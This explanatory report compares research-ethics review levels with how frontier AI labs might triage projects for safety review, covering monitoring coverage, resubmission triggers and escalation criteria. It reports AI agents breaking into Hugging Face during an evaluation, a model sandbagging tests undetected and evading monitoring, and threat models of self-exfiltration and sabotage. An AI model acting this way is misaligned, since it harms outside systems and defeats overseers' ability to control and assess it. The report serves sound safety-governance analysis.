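# Triage rules for deciding which AI projects get intensive internal safety review

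## How research ethics boards sort projects, and what AI labs review

A triage rule assigns each project to a level of safety review before the review begins. Companies that build advanced AI models need such a rule because they start more training runs, tests, research projects and product launches than their safety staff can examine closely. Some projects get intensive review, in which several qualified reviewers study the project in depth and can stop it or attach conditions. The rest get light review, which may be a checklist, a single reviewer, or nothing beyond registration.

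Suppose a lab has six safety reviewers and forty new projects in a month, and an intensive review occupies three reviewers for a week. The lab can then intensively review eight of the forty. The candidates include a training run for a better coding model, a test of how well an existing model can break into computers, a plan to give staff an AI agent with access to the company's own servers, and a study in which researchers train a small model to lie so that colleagues can test lie detectors on it. The lab has to pick the eight from short descriptions written by the applicants, and the training run has not yet produced a model to test. It can err through over-review, which uses a week of scarce reviewer time on a harmless project, or under-review, which gives a dangerous project less scrutiny than its risk warrants.

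Research ethics boards, the committees that must approve research on people before it starts, have dealt with the same problem for decades. In the United States they are called institutional review boards (IRBs). US agencies estimated in the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) that 3,499 boards carry out 675,390 reviews a year, about 193 each, not counting the exempt projects described below. In England, committee members gave more than 75,000 unpaid hours to reviewing applications in 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Performance report 2024-25*.

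### The US levels: exempt, expedited and full-board

The main US rules, known as the Common Rule, cover research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the exempt categories in section 46.104 and sets out expedited review in section 46.110. In practice, a university or hospital asks a series of questions about each proposal and stops at the first answer that determines its level of review. Sleep research can illustrate each question.

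The first step is to decide whether a project is research at all. The Common Rule counts an activity as research if it is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A reporter who interviews insomniacs for a magazine profile can start without review, because journalism about specific individuals falls outside the definition. So do public health surveillance and authorized intelligence work. This decision depends on the activity's purpose, and nobody has to estimate at this stage how much harm it could do.

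The next question is whether the research involves human subjects, meaning living people whom the investigator interacts with or whose identifiable private information or tissue samples the investigator uses. A study of the clinic records of sleep patients who have since died does not, so it needs no further review under this system.

Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the Common Rule's requirements. The eight exempt categories include ordinary classroom research, surveys and interviews, taste tests, and some reuse of existing records. For example, an anonymous online questionnaire for adults about their sleep habits is exempt. The rule doesn't specify who decides whether a project is exempt. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), draft guidance from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), recommends that institutions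 not let investigators decide alone, because of the potential conflict of interest.

A study that fits no exemption can go to expedited review if it carries no more than minimal risk and uses only procedures on a list that HHS (1998) published. For example, researchers may take blood from healthy, nonpregnant adults who weigh at least 110 pounds, up to 550 ml in eight weeks and no more than twice a week. They may also use magnetic resonance imaging if they sedate nobody. A study that scans the brains of healthy adults who sleep badly would normally qualify. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members whom the chair designates, can review the study without a meeting. These reviewers can approve it or require changes, but only the full board can reject it.

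Everything else goes to the full board. For example, a trial of a new sleeping pill falls outside the 1998 list if it needs an investigational new drug application, the filing that precedes human tests of an unapproved drug. The board must discuss the trial at a meeting attended by a majority of its members, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present must approve it. The full board also reviews harmless studies whose methods are not on the list. Because projects must qualify for lighter review and an unfamiliar method disqualifies them, some get more review than they need, but this helps boards catch new kinds of risk. Using shares from a 1998 survey, the agencies estimated that 69% of nonexempt reviews take place at full meetings and 31% are expedited. Boards' habits may well have shifted since that survey.

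### The minimal-risk test and the 2018 revision

A study passes the minimal-risk test if the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The test sets no numerical threshold. Drawing a little blood passes because people have blood drawn at checkups. But the definition does not specify whether the baseline is, for example, a soldier's daily life or an office worker's, so two boards could classify the same study differently.

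The exempt level relies less on this kind of judgment. Its categories mostly describe methods and data handling, so an administrator can often apply them without estimating a probability. The drawback is that a study can fit an exempt category and still contain a risk that the category's drafters did not consider.

In January 2017 the agencies published a major revision of the Common Rule, usually called the 2018 revision, and institutions had to comply with most of it from January 2019. Much of it moved low-risk work to lighter levels of review. It created new exemptions and, with them, a procedure called limited IRB review. If the sleep questionnaire also covered illegal sedatives and the researchers kept respondents' names, a leak could cost someone a job, so the exemption for anonymous surveys would not fit. The study could still be exempt if the board, usually through a single member,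 confirmed that the plan adequately protected privacy and confidentiality. The reviewer could ignore the other approval criteria. Before the revision, according to OHRP, studies of this sort generally needed expedited or full-board review. The agencies had identified a leak as the main danger in such work, so they limited the review to that danger.

The revision also reversed the default for expedited review. An older text of section 46.110 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Expedited review procedures for certain kinds of research*, let a board expedite research on the list "if" it involved no more than minimal risk. The current text allows expedited review "unless the reviewer determines" that the risk is greater, and the institution must keep a record of the reviewer's reasons, so a reviewer who wants more scrutiny now has to justify it. HHS still posts the 1998 list with its original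 introduction, which states that a procedure's presence on the list does not make a study minimal risk. It has also posted an advisory committee's recommendation to rewrite the list around the new presumption, but that recommendation is not law.

Since the revision, boards also no longer have to re-examine expedited studies every year after approval, though they may choose to. They must still re-examine full-board studies at least once a year while the research interventions continue. The change saves a good deal of work, since the agencies estimated that continuing reviews made up 52% of all reviews.

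The agencies acknowledged in the Federal Register that they had no usable data on how boards function or how effective they are, so many of their cost and benefit estimates relied on anecdote. The US levels are best read as a long-tested administrative design, but nobody has shown that they put the line between light and heavy review in the right place.

HHS may return to the subject. In June 2026 it announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up clinical trials. The plan includes roundtables on IRB reform, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The most concrete proposal for boards in the firm's summary is to require only one IRB to review each multi-site trial regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. The summary describes no change to the exempt or expedited levels.

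### Proportionate review in the United Kingdom and Canada

The United Kingdom's lighter level, proportionate review, is for studies that raise "no material ethical issues". A subcommittee handles them by email or online and aims to decide within 21 days. The Health Research Authority's *Proportionate Review* (2026) gives a median of 20 days for 2025. That year 1,191 studies took this route, 30% of those that ethics committees reviewed. The test covers more than physical or psychological risk, so a study that could hurt nobody might still fail it, for example because the researchers plan to deceive the participants.

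The share of studies on the lighter route fell from 33% in 2018 to 21% in 2022, then rose to 30%. The Health Research Authority attributes the fall partly to its own efforts to steer studies to the right level of review and partly to a drop in student research. The steering was necessary because applicants make the first choice of route themselves. When the authority announced its *Proportionate Review toolkit*, it explained that many applications for the lighter route did not meet the criteria and had to move to full review, which delayed them. The toolkit is a set of questions that takes an applicant no more than five minutes. When applicants apply a triage rule to their own work, a second person evidently needs to check the result, even if the applicants gain nothing from a mistake and are only delayed by it.

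Canada's national policy, the Tri-Council Policy Statement, uses the term "proportionate approach". The full board reviews studies by default, but it may delegate minimal-risk studies to one or more of its members. Delegated review is similar to the US expedited level, except that Canada has no federal list of permitted procedures.

### What a frontier lab reviews

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current ability. Its projects are more varied than a hospital's, and they can be dangerous at different times.

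A training run produces a new model or changes an old one. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Testers looking for dangerous abilities try to elicit the model's best performance, sometimes before the company has added safeguards. Internal deployment is the use of a model within the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. A launch makes the model available to customers. Labs also do research in which they deliberately create a dangerous capability, such as the lying model in the example above, so that they can test defenses against it.

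Recent events count against reserving intensive review for launches, even though a launch exposes the most people. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No launch was involved. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the incident as one of two reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

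Internal deployment carries its own risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discusses the possibility that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend could commit sabotage. The company writes that, in the near term, this mostly concerns systems used heavily within major AI companies, where a model would have the opportunity to manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence about their safety. Whether a coding assistant for staff deserves intensive review depends on what it can access, even if it looks like an office tool on a form.

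The labs' main public documents on such risks are frontier safety frameworks, company policies that set out the assessments and safeguards required for particular model capabilities. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger further assessment or stronger protection once a model reaches them. The thresholds most often covered cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and help with biological weapons. Eight of the twelve companies gave conditions under which they would halt development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each area it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release,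 and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

Like the US levels, these frameworks use a stated feature to decide what gets heavier scrutiny, but they sort models, while a triage rule has to sort projects. Two teams may use the same model, one to summarize meeting notes and the other to run thousands of agents against a practice network, and the model's capability level is the same for both. METR lists nine elements that recur across the policies, including thresholds, security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and the timing of evaluations, but not a procedure for reviewing individual research projects. Some labs may have such a procedure internally, but the published frameworks do not provide one.

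### Where the comparison breaks down

Ethics boards and AI labs both have to sort projects with too few reviewers, incomplete information and applicants who want to start soon, but they are trying to prevent very different harms. An IRB protects the people who take part in a study. Researchers can usually identify them, explain the risks to them and ask for their consent. Under the Common Rule, a board weighing risks against benefits "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". For a lab, those effects are most of the problem, because a stolen or misused model might hurt outsiders who never consented to the risk. A lab that copied the ethics boards' definition of risk would exclude the cases it most needs to catch.

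The minimal-risk test also does not transfer to AI projects. It compares a study's risks with those of daily life, which works for a blood draw but not for a model that might help someone build a weapon, where the harm may be very unlikely but enormous.

Because serious accidents are rare, a lab also has little experience from which to judge its triage rule. If each project on a lab's light track had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident, the lab would have about a 61% chance of completing 500 such projects without one, and its staff might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the light track was safe. US boards together handle about 513,000 protocols a year, by the agencies' estimate. Harm at the same rate would occur in about 500 of them, enough for someone to notice a pattern if boards reported the cases.

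Ethics boards also apply rules that they did not write. An IRB cannot redefine minimal risk, and university officials cannot approve a study that the board has not approved. Anthropic, by contrast, calls its policy "our voluntary framework" and issued five versions of it between February and July 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since the first of the five, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to follow alone. Anthropic's reason, which no hospital could offer its IRB, is that a careful developer that paused by itself might let less careful ones take the lead.

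The contrast was sharper a few years ago. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document that explains how its practices line up with the Californian and European requirements. The company still writes the framework and proposes the thresholds, and the law mainly requires it to have them and follow them.

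The remaining difference is timing. A medical protocol describes in advance what researchers will do to participants. Researchers must report proposed changes to the board and, except to remove an immediate hazard, wait for approval before making them. Boards conduct annual reviews partly because surprises still happen. In a training run, by contrast, the team is trying to produce abilities that no earlier model had, and it learns which ones it has produced by testing the model during and after the run. The project's initial classification can therefore become wrong even if everyone follows the plan. An annual review could easily miss such changes. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face break-in and the early results from Astra had both come in "the past several weeks".

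## What has to be submitted for triage, and when it must be submitted again

A triage rule can only classify the projects that people submit. Suppose a lab starts 100 dangerous projects. Staff submit 80, and the rule sends 90% of those to intensive review, so reviewers examine 72. A perfect rule would raise that number to 80, but if staff submitted every project, the original rule would raise it to 90. The 20 unsubmitted projects are also hard for the lab to learn from, because it has no form or classification to check later.

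Before a lab chooses the features that call for intensive review, it has to decide what staff must submit and which later changes require them to submit it again.

### Quality improvement and the definition of research

Because the Common Rule defines research by its purpose, the same activity may or may not count as research. Suppose the nurses on a hospital ward try to help patients sleep by dimming the lights at ten and skipping routine checks between midnight and five. The ward manager compares how many sleeping pills patients take before and after the change. If the manager only wants to run the ward better, this is quality improvement, and the Common Rule doesn't require a board to review it. If the manager designed the comparison to find out whether the routine works in hospitals generally, it is research and enters the review system. The patients face the same risks either way, such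 as deteriorating at three without anyone noticing until five.

Many projects have both purposes. Chaney, Rabuck and colleagues (2008), in *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research*, described six years of work to introduce a better way of treating depression in US Veterans Health Administration clinics. The team helped the clinics adopt it and studied how the adoption went. They sent more than 100 applications, amendments and renewals to 13 ethics boards, and reported that there was no official consensus on whether or how boards should review such work.

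At one site, the team submitted the project in four parts. The board exempted an expert panel on how to run the program and interviews with staff, and it reviewed a survey of clinicians' opinions. The last part was decision-support software for clinicians, which participants in the study had developed. The board did not consider the software research, so it acknowledged receiving it but did not review it. Yet such software can affect a patient's treatment more directly than an opinion survey.

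Chaney and colleagues, writing as applicants, complained mainly of over-review. They argued that boards applied drug-trial standards to projects whose main risk was a leak of confidential information. This is one team's experience, so it can't show how often boards misclassify such work. But the 2018 revision of the Common Rule kept the "generalizable knowledge" test, and the ambiguity remains.

An AI lab would have the same problem if it told staff to submit their "research". A researcher who lets an AI agent change the company's servers to study the agent's behavior would have to submit the project, but an engineer who gives the same agent the same permissions to speed up software builds would not, because that work is engineering. The agent could do the same damage in both cases. Someone could deliberately mislabel work to avoid review, but the engineer in this example has described the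 work honestly.

The lab can avoid this by basing the duty to submit on what a model can do and reach, whatever the purpose of the work. OpenAI used this kind of criterion immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, when it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Nobody had to decide whether a run was research, testing or maintenance.

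### Choosing the unit of review

The lab also has to decide what a single submission covers. Suppose it trains a new coding model, tests the model's hacking skills, lets a team of twenty try it, gives it to all staff and finally sells it. The lab's choice of what counts as one submission affects what reviewers learn about these steps.

| Unit | What reviewers can examine | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
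| Model | Its measured abilities, and the safeguards that those abilities call for | Differences between projects that use the same model; the period before anyone has tested it |
| Training run | The training method, and what the model can reach while it trains | Tests and uses of the finished model |
| Evaluation | The test environment, and what the model could reach from it | The training before the test and the use after it |
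| Deployment | Who gets the model, with which tools and safeguards | Everything that happens before the first users get access |
| Research proposal | The plan, and any dangerous ability that the team intends to create | Engineering work, and systems that many projects share |

OpenAI's documents now use several of these units. Its Preparedness Framework sorts models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety documentation for individual training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI emphasizes containing models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). For internal deployment, it emphasizes testing and closely monitoring the model's behavior, and for external deployment, preventing misuse and misaligned behavior at scale. A lab that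 combines units this way still has to make sure every activity belongs to at least one of them.

Some rules require only projects above a certain size to be submitted. The scope of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, depends on legal thresholds for computing power, while the scope of its Preparedness Framework does not. Computing power is easy to measure, and a lab knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. But a short additional run can remove a capable model's safeguards with very little computing power, and nobody would have to submit that run if the lab relied on a size threshold alone.

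Deployment can also mean different things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit grades nine AI companies on safety, distinguishes two levels of internal access. With "development access", only particular teams can use a model, to test it or develop it further. With "broad deployment", many teams use it for normal work. If the lab in the example required a submission only for broad deployment, it would not triage the trial with the team of twenty, even though it knows less about the model during the trial than it will later.

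Reviewers who look at one project at a time can also overlook shared infrastructure. After the July incident, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable services shared by parts of its research environment and reduced standing privileges, the access that accounts hold permanently. A shared service may support hundreds of projects without appearing as a risk on any of their forms, so the team that maintains it should submit it separately.

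The most useful unit to submit is probably the workload, meaning a particular model doing a particular kind of task with particular tools and access. Two teams using the same model for different tasks would submit different workloads. The lab would also keep one record for each model, with its test results and a list of every workload that uses it.

How finely a team should divide its work depends partly on how much administration each submission creates. When the depression researchers submitted their project in parts, the board could match each part to a suitable level of review, and an overview of the whole project let it judge the parts in context. But each part was a separate application with its own modifications and renewals, and over time this became a burden for both the team and the board. A lab that runs the same test 300 times, with one model in one environment, should need only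 one submission. If the team wants to give the model internet access in some of those runs, it should submit those runs separately.

### How OpenAI widened its monitoring in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI learned what can go wrong when a company leaves work out of monitoring because it seems less risky. This monitoring uses automated systems to examine what a model does while it works. Triage happens before the work starts, but it also requires the company to decide what to include.

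Before the July incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. The company considered these workloads the highest-risk because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor all other training and inference (running a trained model) in which models used tools.

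This was a sensible way to use a limited monitoring budget, but the incident began in an evaluation. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Monitoring might have revealed that mistake.

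After the emergency stop, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way for models to execute code. Its staff then reviewed the paused workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes. On August 18, a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and the company was moving safety and alignment work first. Its staff were in effect triaging work that had already started, while research teams waited.

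OpenAI also wrote broader rules for monitoring. On August 7, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all inference in which Astra used tools. By August 18, it also required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In September, OpenAI announced that it had added monitoring to all tool-using inference in Astra's external deployment. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from late October, describes a layered internal monitoring system that uses probes of the model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to what these find.

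That month, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a study for METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported gaps in the system as it stood on July 21, before the expansion. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from the more powerful models was eligible for monitoring at that time, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026).

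The August rules rely mostly on facts that staff can look up: which model a team is using, whether the activity is training, evaluation or other inference, and whether the model has tools. Only the model's capability takes much judgment to assess, and OpenAI misjudged it before July. A lab can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by treating each untested model as at least as capable as its strongest existing one until tests show otherwise. For a few weeks, some harmless workloads would then get more attention than they need.

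Monitoring a large share of a lab's inference takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, monitoring a quarter of a lab's inference would add 5% to its total inference compute, and monitoring all of it would add 20%. Investigating incidents also takes compute. Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

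Registering a workload takes far less work than monitoring it, since the lab needs only a short form and could fill in much of it automatically. A lab can therefore register every workload even if it can monitor only some of them. It could also require registration before granting computing time or access to tools. Staff would then have a practical reason to submit their work, and reviewers would not have to rely on people remembering a policy.

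### What labs require before internal deployment

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether external safety tests had finished before or after they deployed the model broadly among their own staff. OpenAI said after, and one other company said before. A third said it had completed the external tests of hacking, situational awareness and scheming before deployment, but not necessarily the rest. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it, and scheming is secretly pursuing goals that the model's developers did not intend.

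The companies' formal requirements differed just as much. One had no requirements for internal deployment, and another required the same risk management effort as for external deployment. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models and said the rule also covers models it expects to reach that level. It said it had no Critical models, so by this account it would have had to add safeguards during development only for a model it expected to become Critical.

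The Future of Life Institute asked companies about internal deployment again for its 2026 index, for which it collected evidence until June 3. OpenAI's external tests had again come after broad internal deployment, and the institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before deploying internally. Another company reported that its external tests had come first. One company besides OpenAI described formal requirements for internal deployment, which were less strict than those for external deployment and covered hacking, scheming, situational awareness and the automation of AI research.

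OpenAI had changed its answer about requirements since November. It now wrote that internal deployment deserves attention once a model reaches the High level of hacking ability, because such a model might succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. OpenAI was working on evaluations, safeguards and operating procedures for this risk, and reported that its monitoring system ran across "all standard internal coding agent deployments".

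The Hugging Face incident followed in July. OpenAI's answer may have been accurate, since an evaluation is not a standard deployment of a coding agent, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company monitored its agents in general. A lab that reports full coverage should therefore state which activities it counted. The answers are also self-reported, and too few companies answered the questions on internal deployment to establish what is normal in the industry.

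### When a project has to come back

Ethics boards look at a project again when researchers want to change it, when a scheduled review is due, or when something unexpected goes wrong. Under the Common Rule, a single reviewer can approve a minor change to an approved study. The rule also requires institutions to have written procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that put participants or others at risk.

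Amendments matter most for projects that nobody can fully plan in advance. The depression researchers worked in cycles of trying a change in a clinic, studying the result and adjusting the program, so they could not describe every step in their first application. At most sites they submitted the fullest plan they could and sent modifications later. When a board had exempted the project, they asked its representative whether a proposed modification would change that decision. This worked because the team asked. Boards depend more on researchers to notice when a project needs a higher level of review since the 2018 revision ended mandatory annual review for most expedited studies.

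AI labs have the same difficulty, and their projects can change within days. An obvious reason to classify a project again is that the model gets new tools. An agent that could only read code may be allowed to run it, or an evaluation that began offline may need the internet. OpenAI's August rules required monitoring for an evaluation of a model at Sol's level only if the model had tools, so a team that added tools partway through had to start monitoring.

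A project should also be submitted again when the model gets more autonomy, for example when it works for days instead of minutes or when people stop approving each step. In July 2026 OpenAI staff discussed an unreleased model that the company had deployed internally and then taken down for further testing. One of them, Dean W. Ball, wrote that "novel risks can emerge" as AI systems become able to work for longer, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. OpenAI had found the problems by observing the model in use. A lab that classified projects only at the start would have no set procedure for acting on such observations.

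Removing safeguards changes a project even if the model's abilities stay the same. To test what a model can do, labs sometimes use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In the November 2025 survey, two companies reported that they restrict these versions and grant access for a limited time to staff who apply with a legitimate research need. Anyone who still needs the model when access runs out has to apply again, so the permission doesn't automatically carry over into a different project.

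Further training is harder to handle because a lab has to decide how much of it produces a new model. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the model's safety tests and its release. Under its safety framework, the company counted an earlier version, 3.0 Pro, as its last "new" flagship model. That judgment may have been reasonable, but if a lab has no stated rule, the people who did the extra training may end up deciding whether it matters. A lab could repeat a short set of tests after any further training and reclassify the model's projects if the results change noticeably.

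A new finding about a model's abilities can affect many projects at once. When OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the new monitoring requirement applied to all tool-using inference with the model, including work whose plans had not changed. The teams doing that work had no amendment to report, so someone else has to find the projects that such a finding affects. To make this possible, each model's record should list the workloads that use it.

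Incidents and monitoring alerts should also lead to a new classification. Under OpenAI's August rules, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A lab could require the team to resubmit the paused workload before restarting it, since the original classification evidently rested on a wrong assumption about the model or its environment.

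If each of these events led to a full review, reviewers would soon have no time for new projects. In most cases the team only needs to answer the original questions again, and reviewers step in only if an answer has changed. A lab can detect some of these events automatically, because its systems already record when someone starts a training job or gives an agent access to a new tool. A gradual loss of human supervision is harder to detect, since a team may stop checking what its agent does. Light-track approvals should therefore expire after a fixed period. A lab might start with three months and adjust the period once it knows how often a project's second classification differs from its first.

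## Which features of a project should trigger intensive review

Once staff have registered their workloads, the lab needs escalation criteria, which are stated features that move a project to a higher level of review. Suppose a team wants to run an unreleased model on a hacking test for three days, with code execution but no internet access. The lab has to decide in advance whether the use of an unreleased model, the hacking subject, the length of the run or the code execution is enough to trigger intensive review.

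Companies and regulators mostly use four kinds of criteria. They list the types of project that need review, set capability thresholds, consider how much has changed since the last assessment, or leave the decision to a reviewer's judgment.

### Four kinds of escalation criterion

Lists of project types are the easiest triggers to apply. For example, OpenAI wants its proposed safety documentation to apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run. A team knows whether it is doing such a run, and nobody has to estimate how dangerous the run is.

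A list of dangerous project types can include only what its drafters have thought of, so an unfamiliar project goes to light review. A lab that had listed only large training runs and public launches would have missed the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A lab could instead do as US ethics boards do and list what qualifies for light review, such as summarizing documents with a released model that has no tools. Everything else would then get intensive review, including more projects that don't need it.

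A capability threshold ties the level of review to the harm a model could do. It covers projects that nobody thought to list, since a model that can break into hospital networks can do so even in a project that sounds harmless. But the lab has to know what the model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later draw out more ability. Models can also underperform deliberately. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could do this on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. If a lab underestimates a model, as OpenAI did before July, it misclassifies every project that uses that model.

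The third kind of criterion compares a project with work the lab has already assessed. A lab that has studied one coding agent closely can spend little time on fifty near copies. But small changes can add up without triggering a review. Suppose a lab requires a new review when a model's score on a fixed test rises by 20% over the previous version, and five successive updates each raise it by 15%. None of them triggers a review, yet the score doubles. The lab can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that had an intensive review, so that the second update triggers a new one. Comparison with earlier work still depends on the quality of the earlier review, because any danger the reviewers missed carries over to every project that resembles the one they approved.

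A reviewer using judgment can catch a project that the rule's drafters never imagined, and even rules that look mechanical rely on judgment. Under OpenAI's framework, test scores help determine whether a model has reached a threshold, but a group of company leaders weighs all the evidence and also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Two reviewers may disagree, however, and a reviewer under deadline pressure can usually find a reason to choose the light track. Nobody can easily show afterwards that the reviewer broke the rule, because it required only a judgment.

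A lab can keep much of the benefit of reviewers' judgment by letting any reviewer escalate a project that met no trigger. A project that met a trigger stays in intensive review unless its team wins a formal appeal.

### Hard triggers and weighted scores

A lab that uses several criteria needs a rule for combining them. It can use a weighted score, where reviewers rate each feature and the project gets intensive review if the weighted average is high enough. Or it can use a hard trigger, where one sufficiently serious feature is enough.

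Suppose a lab rates projects from 1 to 10 on seven features and escalates those that average at least 4. A biology team wants to train a small offline model to predict which mutations would make a virus more contagious. Another team wants to give an ordinary coding assistant somewhat broader permissions.

| Project | Hazardous subject | Each of the other six features | Average | Averaging rule | Hard trigger at 8 |
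|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus model | 10 | 1 | 2.3 | Light track | Intensive review |
| Coding assistant | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | Intensive review | Light track |

Averaging the ratings puts this project on the light track by mistake, because six low ratings outweigh the one that matters. The model's small size and lack of internet access don't make its virus predictions any less dangerous once someone has them.

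If the lab gave hazardous subjects triple weight, the virus model would average exactly 4 and get intensive review. But a project rated 10 for network access and 1 for everything else would then average 2.0, down from 2.3. Tripling every weight would leave all the averages unchanged. Averaging also lets a team just above the cutoff escape review by improving a feature that has little to do with the danger.

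Hard triggers have two weaknesses. Their false positives accumulate. If seven independent triggers each caught 5% of harmless projects, together they would catch about 30%. Hard triggers can also miss a project with several moderate features that are dangerous in combination. For example, an agent with fair hacking skills, some network access and a weekend without supervision might not meet any of the triggers.

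To avoid missing combinations of features, triage rules can name them explicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. This ability alone does not count as High or Critical. But if the model also reaches High in one of the tracked areas, the framework calls for a report on safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might cause harm without any malicious user. Scores are still useful for deciding which escalated projects to review first.

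### OpenAI's thresholds and the classification of Astra

OpenAI currently tracks three areas of AI ability. An ability qualifies if it has a plausible path to severe harm, tests can measure it, and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

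| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
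| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer for each of them would have in 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of its 2024 length for several months |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High in any area needs stronger security controls. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. In cybersecurity, it needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment as well, though *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, qualified this last requirement with "probably". For Critical models, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The same analysis noted that the framework did not specify them.

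OpenAI's framework applies to a new or updated deployment if the model might plausibly reach one of these thresholds and no existing safeguards report addresses the resulting risks. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, an internal agent that substantially advances the frontier, and a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as a release of its weights. A fine-tuned version of a model that was below the High threshold normally needs nothing extra unless there is reason to suspect a large gain in ability.

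Astra was the first test of the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Without waiting for proof, it tightened network and tool access, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown in development until the right safeguards were in place.

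A slowdown is less than the halt that the framework requires for Critical models. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, or that the new controls were the safeguards the framework refers to. Outsiders could not check the second reply because OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical safeguards beforehand.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was Critical. Astra had scored perfectly on a benchmark in which models must turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

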